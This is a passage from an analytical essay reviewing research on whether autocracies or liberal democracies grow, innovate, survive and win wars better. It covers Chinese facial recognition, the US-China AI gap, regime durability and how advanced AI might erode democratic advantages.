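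To test whether facial recognition reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues checked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police already had more of the software. Counting later protests would have been misleading, because places that expected trouble bought more of it. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the standard errors are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

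A year after buying facial recognition, the police also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs.

The suppliers then became more productive. Beraja and colleagues found that within two years of its first police contract from a place with above-average unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were commercial products, such as systems for shops. Firms with these contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government in a place with similar unrest.

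A police contract brings a firm money and, often, a huge collection of faces to train its software on. Other government contracts in the same places led to fewer new products than police contracts did, although in one version of the analysis the difference lost statistical significance after controlling for firm and contract size. Police contracts from calmer places raised commercial output about as much as those that followed unrest. Repression therefore seems to have helped mainly by creating demand and supplying data.

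A liberal state can also stimulate technology by buying it, as the American military did with the research that led to the internet. But if it limits surveillance, its firms lose the revenue and data they would get from selling it surveillance technology, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage, at least in facial recognition.

*AI-tocracy* is the clearest evidence that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but the loop it documents is small. It measures innovation by counting registered software releases, most of which Beraja and colleagues regard as minor inventions. Only about 1% of the firms with these contracts exported anything. Other facial-recognition firms did not suffer, but engineers may have left other AI fields or other industries, where the study could not detect the loss. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that Chinese innovation in AI comes mainly from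 repression, or that AI is the main reason for the regime's stability. They suggest that something similar happened with Soviet aerospace and chemistry in imperial Germany, where rulers also gained power from the technology they funded.

### The United States and China

At the end of 2026, China's best AI models trail the best American ones by some months, and the strongest models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. If repression crippled innovation at the frontier, China should be much further behind.

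China has done this with much less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The gap may be narrowing. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek now uses Huawei chips to serve a substantial share of the people using one of its latest models.

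Copying explains some of China's success. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is much cheaper than discovering how to build the stronger model. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. If the American official is right, China's position is better evidence that an autocracy can follow closely than that it can lead.

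The remaining gap can't be attributed to autocracy alone, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. China has about four times as many people and a much lower income per head. American companies started earlier and had more money to spend. Since 2022, the United States has also restricted which advanced chips and chip-making machines China can buy. Any of these could explain a lag of some months. China might already have caught up without the restrictions, or a freer China might have taken the lead years ago, and a comparison of only two countries can't rule out either possibility.

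Regime type looks less decisive when the comparison includes other countries. Japan, Germany and India are democracies, and none has produced models as strong as China's. Russia, an autocracy, hasn't either. Size and wealth seem to matter a great deal, and there are too few large, rich countries to compare regimes while holding size and wealth constant.

Changes within one country would be more informative. If the United States lifted its chip export restrictions and China caught up within two years under the same government, the chip shortage would be a more likely explanation for China's lag than censorship. If China had all the chips it wanted and still depended on distilling American models, Popper and Hayek's argument would look much stronger.

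## Which regimes last longer and fight better?

A civil war or an invasion can destroy much of what a country gained in forty years of growth and invention. How well a state competes therefore depends on its resilience as well as on how fast it grows and invents. Researchers can measure resilience by how steady the economy is, how long the regime keeps power and how often the state wins its wars. A regime may do well on one of these and badly on another. North Korea's ruling family, for example, has held power since 1948, through a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

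### Booms and collapses

Autocracies have more economic disasters than democracies. According to a V-Dem briefing, 7% of democracies had negative growth from 1990 to 2009, compared with more than 30% of autocracies. These shares probably refer to single years or to averages over the period, since most rich democracies had at least one recession in those decades. In about one autocracy in twenty, the economy shrank by more than 10%. In Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, output fell by around 16% in the worst year.

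The Democracy Action Lab also concludes that democracies' main economic advantage is steadier growth, not faster growth. Its chart only weakly supports this because it shows income levels in 2022. An oil-rich monarchy and a poor dictatorship would be far apart on it even if both economies grew smoothly. *Democracy versus dictatorship?* gives better evidence because it studies periods when a country's growth speeds up or slows down. Party-run autocracies do better than democracies when growth is speeding up, but democracies are more likely to prevent large collapses.

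Autocracies may vary more because so much depends on who is in charge. Recessions often bring leaders down, so comparing growth before and after every change of leader would be misleading. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and checked whether the change was larger than usual for that country.

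They estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The estimate for autocrats is 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. If one autocrat is a standard deviation above average and another is a standard deviation below, their countries' growth would differ by 4.2 points a year. After ten years, the better-run economy would be about 50% larger than the other if both started at the same size.

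China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. But growth was about as likely to fall as to rise when a leader died, so the results don't show that countries do better without their autocrats. Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had strong effects on growth in autocracies without political parties, but they found no effects in autocracies that had them. This fits the evidence that personalist rule is bad for growth while rule by an institution may not be. The comparison with democracies is less certain because only 22 of the 57 leaders were democratic, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few deaths.

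### When steadiness matters more than speed

Large swings in growth slow an economy down even if no rival takes advantage of them. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 4% larger after two years. If it instead grows by 14% in the first year and shrinks by 10% in the second, its average growth rate is still 2%, but it ends up only 2.6% larger.

The greater danger is that one collapse takes a state out of the competition for good. Suppose there are a hundred steady states and a hundred risky ones, all the same size. The risky ones grow 0.4 percentage points faster, but each year 1% of them collapse and never recover. After a century, about 37 risky states are left. Each is about 1.5 times as large as a steady state, but together they produce 55% as much as the steady states. In this example, risky states gain ground as a group only if their extra growth is larger than their yearly chance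 of elimination.

Real collapses are usually not permanent. China recovered from Mao's famine and Germany from its defeat in 1945, though Germany did so under different rulers with different values. Steadiness therefore protects a regime's values more than it protects the country's long-run wealth.

A wide spread in autocracies' growth rates also makes it more likely that one of them will lead. If ten democracies had long-run growth rates averaging 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and ten autocracies had rates averaging 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the fastest democracy would typically grow at about 2.8% a year and the fastest autocracy at about 3.9%. This is because the fastest of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. The slowest country would probably be an autocracy too, but it would have little influence on world politics,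 while other governments might copy the fastest.

That lead could disappear when the leader responsible for it dies. An autocracy is more likely to keep its lead if a party or another body can choose competent successors and restrain bad ones.

### How long do regimes last?

The political scientist Barbara Geddes compares types of autocracy since the Second World War in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). On average, military regimes lasted about 9 years, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones about 23. She attributes the difference to what the people around the ruler stand to lose. Officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, and many prefer that to seeing the army split. Members of a ruling party usually do better by staying in office together, even when they disagree. In a personalist regime, the dictator's friends may lose everything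 when he falls, so they stay loyal, but the regime often doesn't outlive him.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of military regimes would fall within about five years, and half of a group of monarchies within about 34.

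*Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that concentrating power in one man helps military regimes last longer but shortens the life of party regimes. It also gives the ruler strong reasons to cling to power. In the earlier data, 69% of personalist dictators went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of party regimes.

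When an autocratic regime falls, another autocracy replaces it more than half the time. In 1979, for example, clerical rule replaced Iran's monarchy with no democracy in between, but the new rulers wanted a very different society. We therefore can't infer much from the survival of autocracy as a type about whether a particular autocrat's values will last.

In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Przeworski and colleagues used data from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how much longer wealthier democracies can be expected to last.

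| Yearly income per person, 1985 dollars | Expected life of a democracy |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 16 years |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 33 years |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | 100 years |

No democracy in the data collapsed at an income above about $6,000. Poor democracies were about as fragile as military regimes, but rich ones were safer than almost any autocracy. The 100-year figure is extrapolated from forty years of data, so it mainly shows that collapses were rare at the income level it covers.

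Longer records show a similar pattern for full democracies and full autocracies, while regimes that mix features of the two break down most often. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) found this in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, using data on more than 1,900 regimes. One explanation is that a mixed regime can't repress its opponents as thoroughly as a dictatorship, but also doesn't give them a fair chance of winning office. Poverty and slow growth also made breakdown more likely, so a weak economy can bring down a regime even when no foreign rival is involved.

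These counts depend on what qualifies as a breakdown. Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy, but Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes in the same countries and years. Djuve and colleagues record a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults, so some of the breakdowns they count are countries becoming more democratic.

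### The decline of democracy

Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 were becoming more democratic in 2025. Over the same period, the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% to 74%, and the share in liberal democracies fell from 17% to 7%.

A few large countries strongly affect these shares. India has about 18% of the world's people, and V-Dem now classifies it as an autocracy. That change accounts for most of the 24-point rise. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen 10% since its peak in 2012, to its 1995 level.

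Elected governments usually weakened democracy in these countries from inside, most often by censoring the media, which 32 of the 44 governments did. Few of the countries changed because a foreign army or a richer autocracy forced them to. The trend also affects rich countries, including seven members of the European Union, Britain and the United States. Most of these still hold free elections, so the trend doesn't yet contradict Przeworski's finding about rich democracies, but it makes the finding a less reliable guide to the future.

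According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks the current wave of movement away from democracy is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent. Ten of the 18 countries that are becoming more democratic are reversing a recent decline.

### Does digital repression keep autocrats in power?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and has lasted almost 25 since. The internet spread over the same period, and governments learned to censor it, shut it down and use it to watch their critics. Software lets a government watch people with far fewer staff than East Germany's secret police, which needed about one spy for every 66 citizens.

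The threats to dictators changed too. Coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share ended by protests rose from 16% to 23%. A tool that prevents protests should therefore be more useful to a dictator than it used to be.

Frantz and colleagues combined six expert ratings, including those for internet filtering and social media monitoring, into a single index. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest in the following year fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from a base of 58%. In Cambodia, the government temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013 and set up a "Cyber War Team" the next year. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

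The effect on survival is less clear. Dictatorships that scored one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a base of 3.7%. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-unit increase would raise a regime's expected life from about 27 years to about 42. But when a given regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse did not clearly change. Perhaps well-organised regimes both last longer and censor more effectively. The study includes only 41 collapses, so it could also have missed a real benefit.

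When governments increased digital repression, they also used more torture and political killing, probably because they could identify their opponents more easily. Digital repression can also backfire. Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires* describes how the army in Myanmar repeatedly cut off the internet after the 2021 coup, which angered people and drove the opposition to encrypted apps and satellite connections. Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that, in theory, surveillance can increase dissent under some conditions by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate against the government. On present evidence, digital tools help autocrats prevent protests, but it is uncertain whether they keep regimes in power much longer, and more capable AI could change that.

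### Do democracies win more of their wars?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam made the best-known case that democracies fight well. They studied wars between states from 1816 to 1990 and left out draws. The table shows how often each type of regime won.

| Type of regime | Wars it started | Wars its enemy started |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed regime | 58% | 40% |
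| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam offer two explanations. Elected leaders expect voters to punish them for defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Soldiers from democracies also fight with more initiative and under better officers. The advantage fades in long wars, as voters tire of the losses. Reiter and Stam found little evidence that democracies win because they mobilise more of their economies or because other democracies come to their aid.

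A government can build a good record by avoiding wars it cannot win, but that caution does not help when a stronger enemy attacks. The 63% figure is therefore more relevant to a state's survival than the 93%, although it is also affected by selection, because attackers often choose targets that look weak.

Michael Desch replied in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that most of these wars are not fair tests. Some democracies were far stronger than their enemies, and some won alongside autocratic allies that did much of the fighting. The Second World War counts as a win for Britain and the United States, but most of the German soldiers who died in it were fighting the Soviet Union. Desch set such cases aside and found no convincing democratic advantage in the remaining wars.

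If democracies win by picking weak opponents, then by removing one-sided wars he removes the advantage he is trying to measure. He is also left with few wars, and a small sample could easily hide a real difference. Reiter and Stam argued that it is better to keep all the wars and control statistically for each side's strength.

Alexander Downes raised a more technical objection in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had classified every country as either having started a war or been its target, even if it joined after the war began. Joining late is often easier because a government can see who is winning. When Downes put late joiners in a separate category and also counted draws, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win.

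Counting draws can change win rates considerably. Suppose democracies win five wars, lose one and draw four, while autocracies win five and lose five. Excluding draws, democracies win 83% of their wars and autocracies 50%. Including them, both win half, although democracies still lose fewer. The 93% is especially sensitive to such choices because it is based on only fourteen wins and one defeat. Three more failures would reduce it to 78%. Reiter and Stam disputed Downes's coding in a reply the same year.

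Downes also doubts that elections make leaders cautious, since voters can punish a leader for staying out of a war as well as for losing one. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson knew that a quick victory in Vietnam was unlikely, but he sent more troops because he feared that losing South Vietnam would destroy support for his domestic programme.

Other research suggests that armies benefit from traits that often accompany democracy rather than from elections themselves. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long found that better-educated soldiers, good relations between generals and politicians, and differences in culture explained much of democracies' apparent advantage in battle. Autocracies can have some of these too. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that civilian autocracies whose elites can restrain the leader choose their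 wars about as carefully as democracies do. Personalist dictators are more reckless and lose more often.

Autocrats often have to choose between an army that can win and one that can't overthrow them. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, limits training and stops units from communicating with one another. Saddam Hussein did this in Iraq, and his army performed badly for much of its war with Iran. It improved late in the war, after he gave his commanders more freedom. North Vietnam's leaders had less reason to fear their own officers, and their army fought far better than South Vietnam's.

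There is therefore fairly strong evidence that personalist rule weakens an army, but much weaker evidence that democracies beat well-organised party regimes. Neither Desch nor Downes shows that democracies fight clearly worse, so the commitments that come with elections and civil liberties do not seem to have been a serious military handicap.

### Did liberal states win because America was large?

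A few great wars shaped the world more than all the others, and we can learn little about them from averages over many wars. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), the historian Azar Gat argues that liberal states won the struggles of the twentieth century largely because the United States was on their side, and that liberal democracy might well have lost without it. Germany and Japan had efficient capitalist economies, but they were medium-sized countries facing one that covered much of a continent.

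The First World War gives this argument considerable support. In 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's. Russia left the war after its 1917 revolution, which freed German troops to attack in the west. By the armistice in November 1918, about two million American soldiers were in France. Without them, Britain and France might have held out but would have had much less hope of winning.

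The Allied victory in the Second World War is poor evidence that free countries fight better, because it depended so much on Stalin's army. In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Britain and France, not counting their empires, together produced about $470 billion in 1938, in 1990 dollars. Germany (including Austria), Italy and Japan produced about $685 billion, and the United States produced $800 billion. The three liberal powers together had nearly twice the output of their enemies, but Britain and France without America had about two-thirds as much as those enemies. The Soviet Union, which helped the liberal powers, produced about $360 billion.

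But Germany and Japan ended up fighting America partly because of their own decisions. Germany began sinking neutral ships without warning in 1917, even though its leaders knew this might bring the United States into the war. In 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and Hitler declared war on the United States four days later. Britain and France made serious mistakes too, but they did not start a war with the world's largest economy. If autocrats are more likely to provoke stronger countries, as Weeks's findings suggest for personalist ones, then part of the apparent effect of American size is an effect of regime type.

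America's size also came partly from its institutions, since religious freedom and secure property attracted millions of immigrants. But it also grew through conquest and had no strong neighbours, and neither depended on liberal government. Canada and Australia had similar institutions but remained much smaller powers.

The Cold War fits Gat's argument less well. The Soviet Union had more land and people than the United States, but according to the economic historian Angus Maddison, its output was only about 35% of America's in 1950 and never reached half. By the 1970s, Western Europe's combined economy was more than twice the size of the Soviet one, so the Soviet Union would have fallen behind a liberal rival even without America. America's size probably mattered most in the late 1940s, when Western Europe was recovering from the war and could not easily have defended itself against the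 Soviet army.

Gat accepts that the Soviet Union failed for economic reasons. But its defeat is mainly evidence against central planning, and an autocracy can give up planning without holding elections, as China began to do in 1978. China's population is so much larger than America's that it could match total American output with a quarter of the output per person.

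## Would advanced AI remove the advantages of liberal states?

The advantages measured so far come from a world where people do nearly all the work. For example, democracies enrol more children in school, but that helps them compete only while educated people can do things that machines can't do more cheaply. A state with advanced AI might lose little strength by closing its schools.

In the past, new technology often made ordinary people more useful to their rulers, or more dangerous. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Engelsberg Ideas) that technology and liberalism strengthened each other for three centuries. Factories brought workers together, which let them press as a group for rights and eventually for the vote. He fears that surveillance will have the opposite effect, and cites the research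 on how unrest in China led the police to buy facial recognition. That research covers one technology in one country, so it is weak evidence that the whole pattern has reversed.

### Do rulers still need their people?

Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) predicts that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. Garfinkel, who also worked on "Anarchy as Architect", starts from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide an estate among its farmers and lose little output. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from tax-funded schools because they needed educated workers. Refusing people the vote also became riskier, since crowds could gather quickly in cities and governments needed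 conscripts for mass armies.

Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and owners would no longer benefit from schools. A large population living on welfare might demand much more redistribution, so elites would have more to fear from elections. If machines could also suppress protests, elites could cancel elections at less risk.

Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only two hundred. He sees about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, provided that people and states still exist. He bases this estimate on judgment and does not count how often trends reverse or last. Some, such as European witch-hunting, reversed within two centuries, while the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted far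 longer. He also warns that theories about why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

Rulers need people to carry out their orders as well as to produce things. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even a totalitarian government has to staff its police, and that police and soldiers can refuse to act. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that Iran's AI cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived because its forces, helped by foreign militias, shot protesters and may have killed more than thirty thousand. Both governments depended on armed people being willing to fire. Robots that always obeyed would end that dependence, though no government has an army of them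 yet.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend the opposite view, that markets and democracy will remain the best institutions even in the far future. One of their arguments uses selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a government of a thousand citizens can spend $1 million either on public works worth $5,000 to each citizen or on cash payments to the leader's supporters. A leader who needs 501 supporters could pay each about $2,000, so public works would win more support, but a leader who needs only 50 could pay each $20,000, so cash would be more effective.

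Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AGI would change these incentives for elected leaders. But a ruler with loyal AI systems might not need even 50 supporters. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Goldstein and Salib, says they discussed how AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for a human coalition.

Autocracies might gain most from advanced AI in war. A dictator who fears a coup has to sacrifice skill for loyalty when choosing commanders. AI commanders that were both loyal and skilled would remove that tradeoff, and with it one of the better-supported military advantages of states with constrained leaders.

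People might still have jobs after AGI. Goldstein and Salib explain that people can earn good wages even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines have more valuable work to do and don't compete with people for scarce land and energy. But good wages don't guarantee political influence. If human workers produced only 2% of a country's output, a general strike would reduce output by about 2%, and the government could probably wait for it to end.

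### Are AI states like oil states?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that lives on oil revenue does not need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to build schools or fair courts. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have even stronger incentives of this kind, because AI can replace people throughout the economy and doesn't run out. One warning sign would be a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. That share was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

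Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If AI makes revolt hopeless, autocrats would have less reason to build welfare states as Oman did.

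The evidence that oil damages democracy is mixed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that resource wealth may harm democracy only in some periods, such as the years after the oil price rise of the 1970s. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the pattern changed in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and captured more of the profits. They found that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely from then on.

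Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades before its first big oil discovery. If AI affects politics as oil does, established democracies have a reasonable chance of remaining democratic, while autocracies become less likely to democratise.

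Poorer democracies may be in more danger. Boix warns in *AI and Democracy* that automation could bring factories back to rich countries and leave poorer ones with less industry. Poor democracies have historically been much more likely to collapse than rich ones, so this could reduce the number of liberal states even if all the rich ones stayed liberal.

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, defined a rentier state as one that lives mainly on payments from abroad, which only a few of its people help to collect. A government that taxes privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production. Goldstein and Salib expect that if a single company owned all the AI, voters would tax it heavily or take it over.

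This reply works better for some countries than for others. If ownership is narrow, the government depends on the owners rather than the public. Voters can overrule the owners only while elections still decide who governs, and the pessimists doubt that elections will keep doing so. An autocracy that owns its AI outright looks much like a state that owns its oil.

Redistribution could also create a new weakness. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when people live on government payments instead of paying taxes, the government gains power over them. Norway's citizens share in its oil wealth without this happening, but most of them also work and pay taxes. No country has yet tested what happens when almost nobody works and pays taxes.

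### Could a central planner finally know enough?

Hayek argued that central planners lack the local knowledge that markets use. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI could help planners combine information already recorded, as computers have done for decades. But much useful information stays in people's heads, and some of it doesn't exist until they have to choose. A shopper may not know how much she values a larger kitchen until she sees the price.

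AI might weaken Hayek's argument about production more than they allow. An experienced foreman can't easily write down everything he knows about a factory, but a government could copy an AI foreman's memory to headquarters. Consumers' tastes would still be hard to know. A planner who misjudged them would make people worse off, but might not weaken the army or reduce the number of power stations, so the mistake could do little to hurt the state in a contest for strength.

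Goldstein and Salib also point out that, in standard economic theory, even a perfect planner could not improve on a perfectly competitive market without making somebody worse off. That gives a free country a good reason to keep its markets, but it doesn't show that the country would stay ahead, because a planner who only matched the market would remove the free country's advantage.

They concede that advanced AI would weaken one argument for voting, which is that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. If 101 voters each had a 55% chance of choosing the better policy and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Larger electorates would do even better, but real voters tend to share the same mistakes. If AI advisers became very accurate, counting votes would add little to a government's knowledge, and an autocrat could use the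 same advisers.

### Who tells the ruler the truth?

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn dictators' habit of concentrating information from a weakness into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Farrell restates their argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Officials in autocracies, he writes, distort any figures that affect their careers, and AI trained on those figures repeats the distortions. Free countries have biased AI too, but critics there can point out the errors in public. Farrell describes these as "plausibility claims" rather than tested findings.

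The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a closely related idea. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Adding more censored posts improved the model very little, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter made it significantly more accurate. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so the censors' AI has fewer examples of dissent to learn from.

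This is evidence that repression makes censorship software worse, but the test did not measure whether rulers made worse decisions as a result. It also suggests a remedy. Authoritarian governments could use posts from X or Facebook to make up for gaps in their own data (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Language models trained on large amounts of foreign text may already have part of this benefit. An autocracy would then rely on free societies for information, but it could do so for as long as they kept publishing.

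Anastasopoulos and Lian think that AI surveillance has a flaw that better technology cannot remove. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a threat to the regime, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. If the police act on every alarm, they anger thousands of innocent people, but if they make the system less sensitive, they miss more real threats.

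A second check can change this arithmetic, though they say no amount of computing power can. If a separate system with the same accuracy examined everyone the first had flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain. Investigating ten thousand people closely is too expensive with human analysts but may not be with AI. The two systems would probably share some mistakes, especially if both were trained on the same censored posts, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

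Their other objections are harder to answer with better software, because they concern what people do with it. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that decided where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The officials stopped some protesters but discredited the system. Citizens also adapt, using puns or leaving their phones at home.

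An AI-empowered state would have fewer human officials to distort its figures. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, that an AI adviser could show a leader which people and regulations were delaying a vaccine. A ruler could also check officials' reports against satellite images, as economists already do using images of lights at night.

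AI could give a dictator accurate advice, but he would have to want the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal advisers over competent ones and makes more mistakes. AI that was both loyal and competent would break this cycle. But if engineers feared what would happen to them when their system contradicted the leader, they might build one that flattered him. Nobody has evidence yet on which outcome would be more common.

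### Removing bad leaders and keeping promises

Goldstein and Salib note that voters can correct mistakes even if they understand little about policy, because they only have to see that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the far future, because governments will face more unfamiliar choices and dictators may live much longer. Death has been an important check on autocrats. China's growth rose sharply after Mao died, but a country whose ruler never died, or left power to an AI that shared his views, would not get the same chance to change course.

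Good AI advice might still prevent the worst disasters. An adviser that could forecast harvests would probably have warned Mao against the policies that led to famine, and if rulers listened to such warnings, democracies would lose some of their advantage in steadiness. They would still have the advantage that elections, unlike advice, can remove a ruler whose plan is working but whose aims are cruel. Being able to remove him greatly benefits the people he rules, although it need not make their country stronger.

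The benefit also depends on who controls the machines. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers stop obeying the president's orders. If an AI army obeyed one person instead of whoever lawfully held the office, losing an election might not remove that person from power.

Limits on rulers have also encouraged investment. If an investor thinks the government has a 5% chance each year of seizing a data centre, the project has to earn roughly 5 percentage points more a year to be worth building. Courts that reliably protect property reduce the extra return investors need. This advantage shrinks if the state pays for new data centres and robot factories out of the profits from earlier ones, since it then has no private investors to reassure. An autocracy that needed foreign chips or loans would still have to convince outsiders that it would keep its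 promises.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument about promises draws on a model of revolution by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which the rich offer to share their wealth when the poor threaten to revolt. The poor refuse because they expect the rich to take the money back once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, since the poor majority can then keep taxes high. If AI made revolt impossible, the rich would have no reason to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib think new technology might instead give ordinary people cheap, powerful weapons, which would make such promises more valuable, but both outcomes are speculative.

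Protecting voters and protecting investors can also conflict. Goldstein and Salib reassure the public that a majority could expropriate a dominant AI company, and they accept that doing so would slow growth. Investors who expected this might invest elsewhere. Unless it could commit to a fixed and moderate tax, a democracy might therefore grow more slowly than an autocracy that had no need to share.

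### An overmighty state and a hollowed-out one

A liberal state could also lose its freedom if its government became too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. They argue that AGI could push a country out of this corridor, either toward a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone, or toward an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority as companies and private groups gain AI it cannot match.

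They look for these dangers at three levels. Within an agency, software may take over decisions that officials now make with some discretion, such as whether to excuse a late form. An agency may then reorganise itself around connected AI systems instead of departments of people, which makes it harder to identify who is responsible for a decision. Across the country, AI may change how citizens tell their government what they want.

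Ordinary uses of AI could hollow out the state. If AI let everyone file an expert appeal against every tax bill, a tax office staffed by people might stop functioning. A government would risk paralysis if it refused to automate, but if it automated everything, it might no longer need its citizens' cooperation.

Buying AI does not automatically make a government more capable, either. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a system correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up the alerts. Their larger argument about AGI is theoretical, since nobody has observed a government that uses it. To avoid both dangers, they recommend technology that protects privacy, meaningful human oversight in agencies, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

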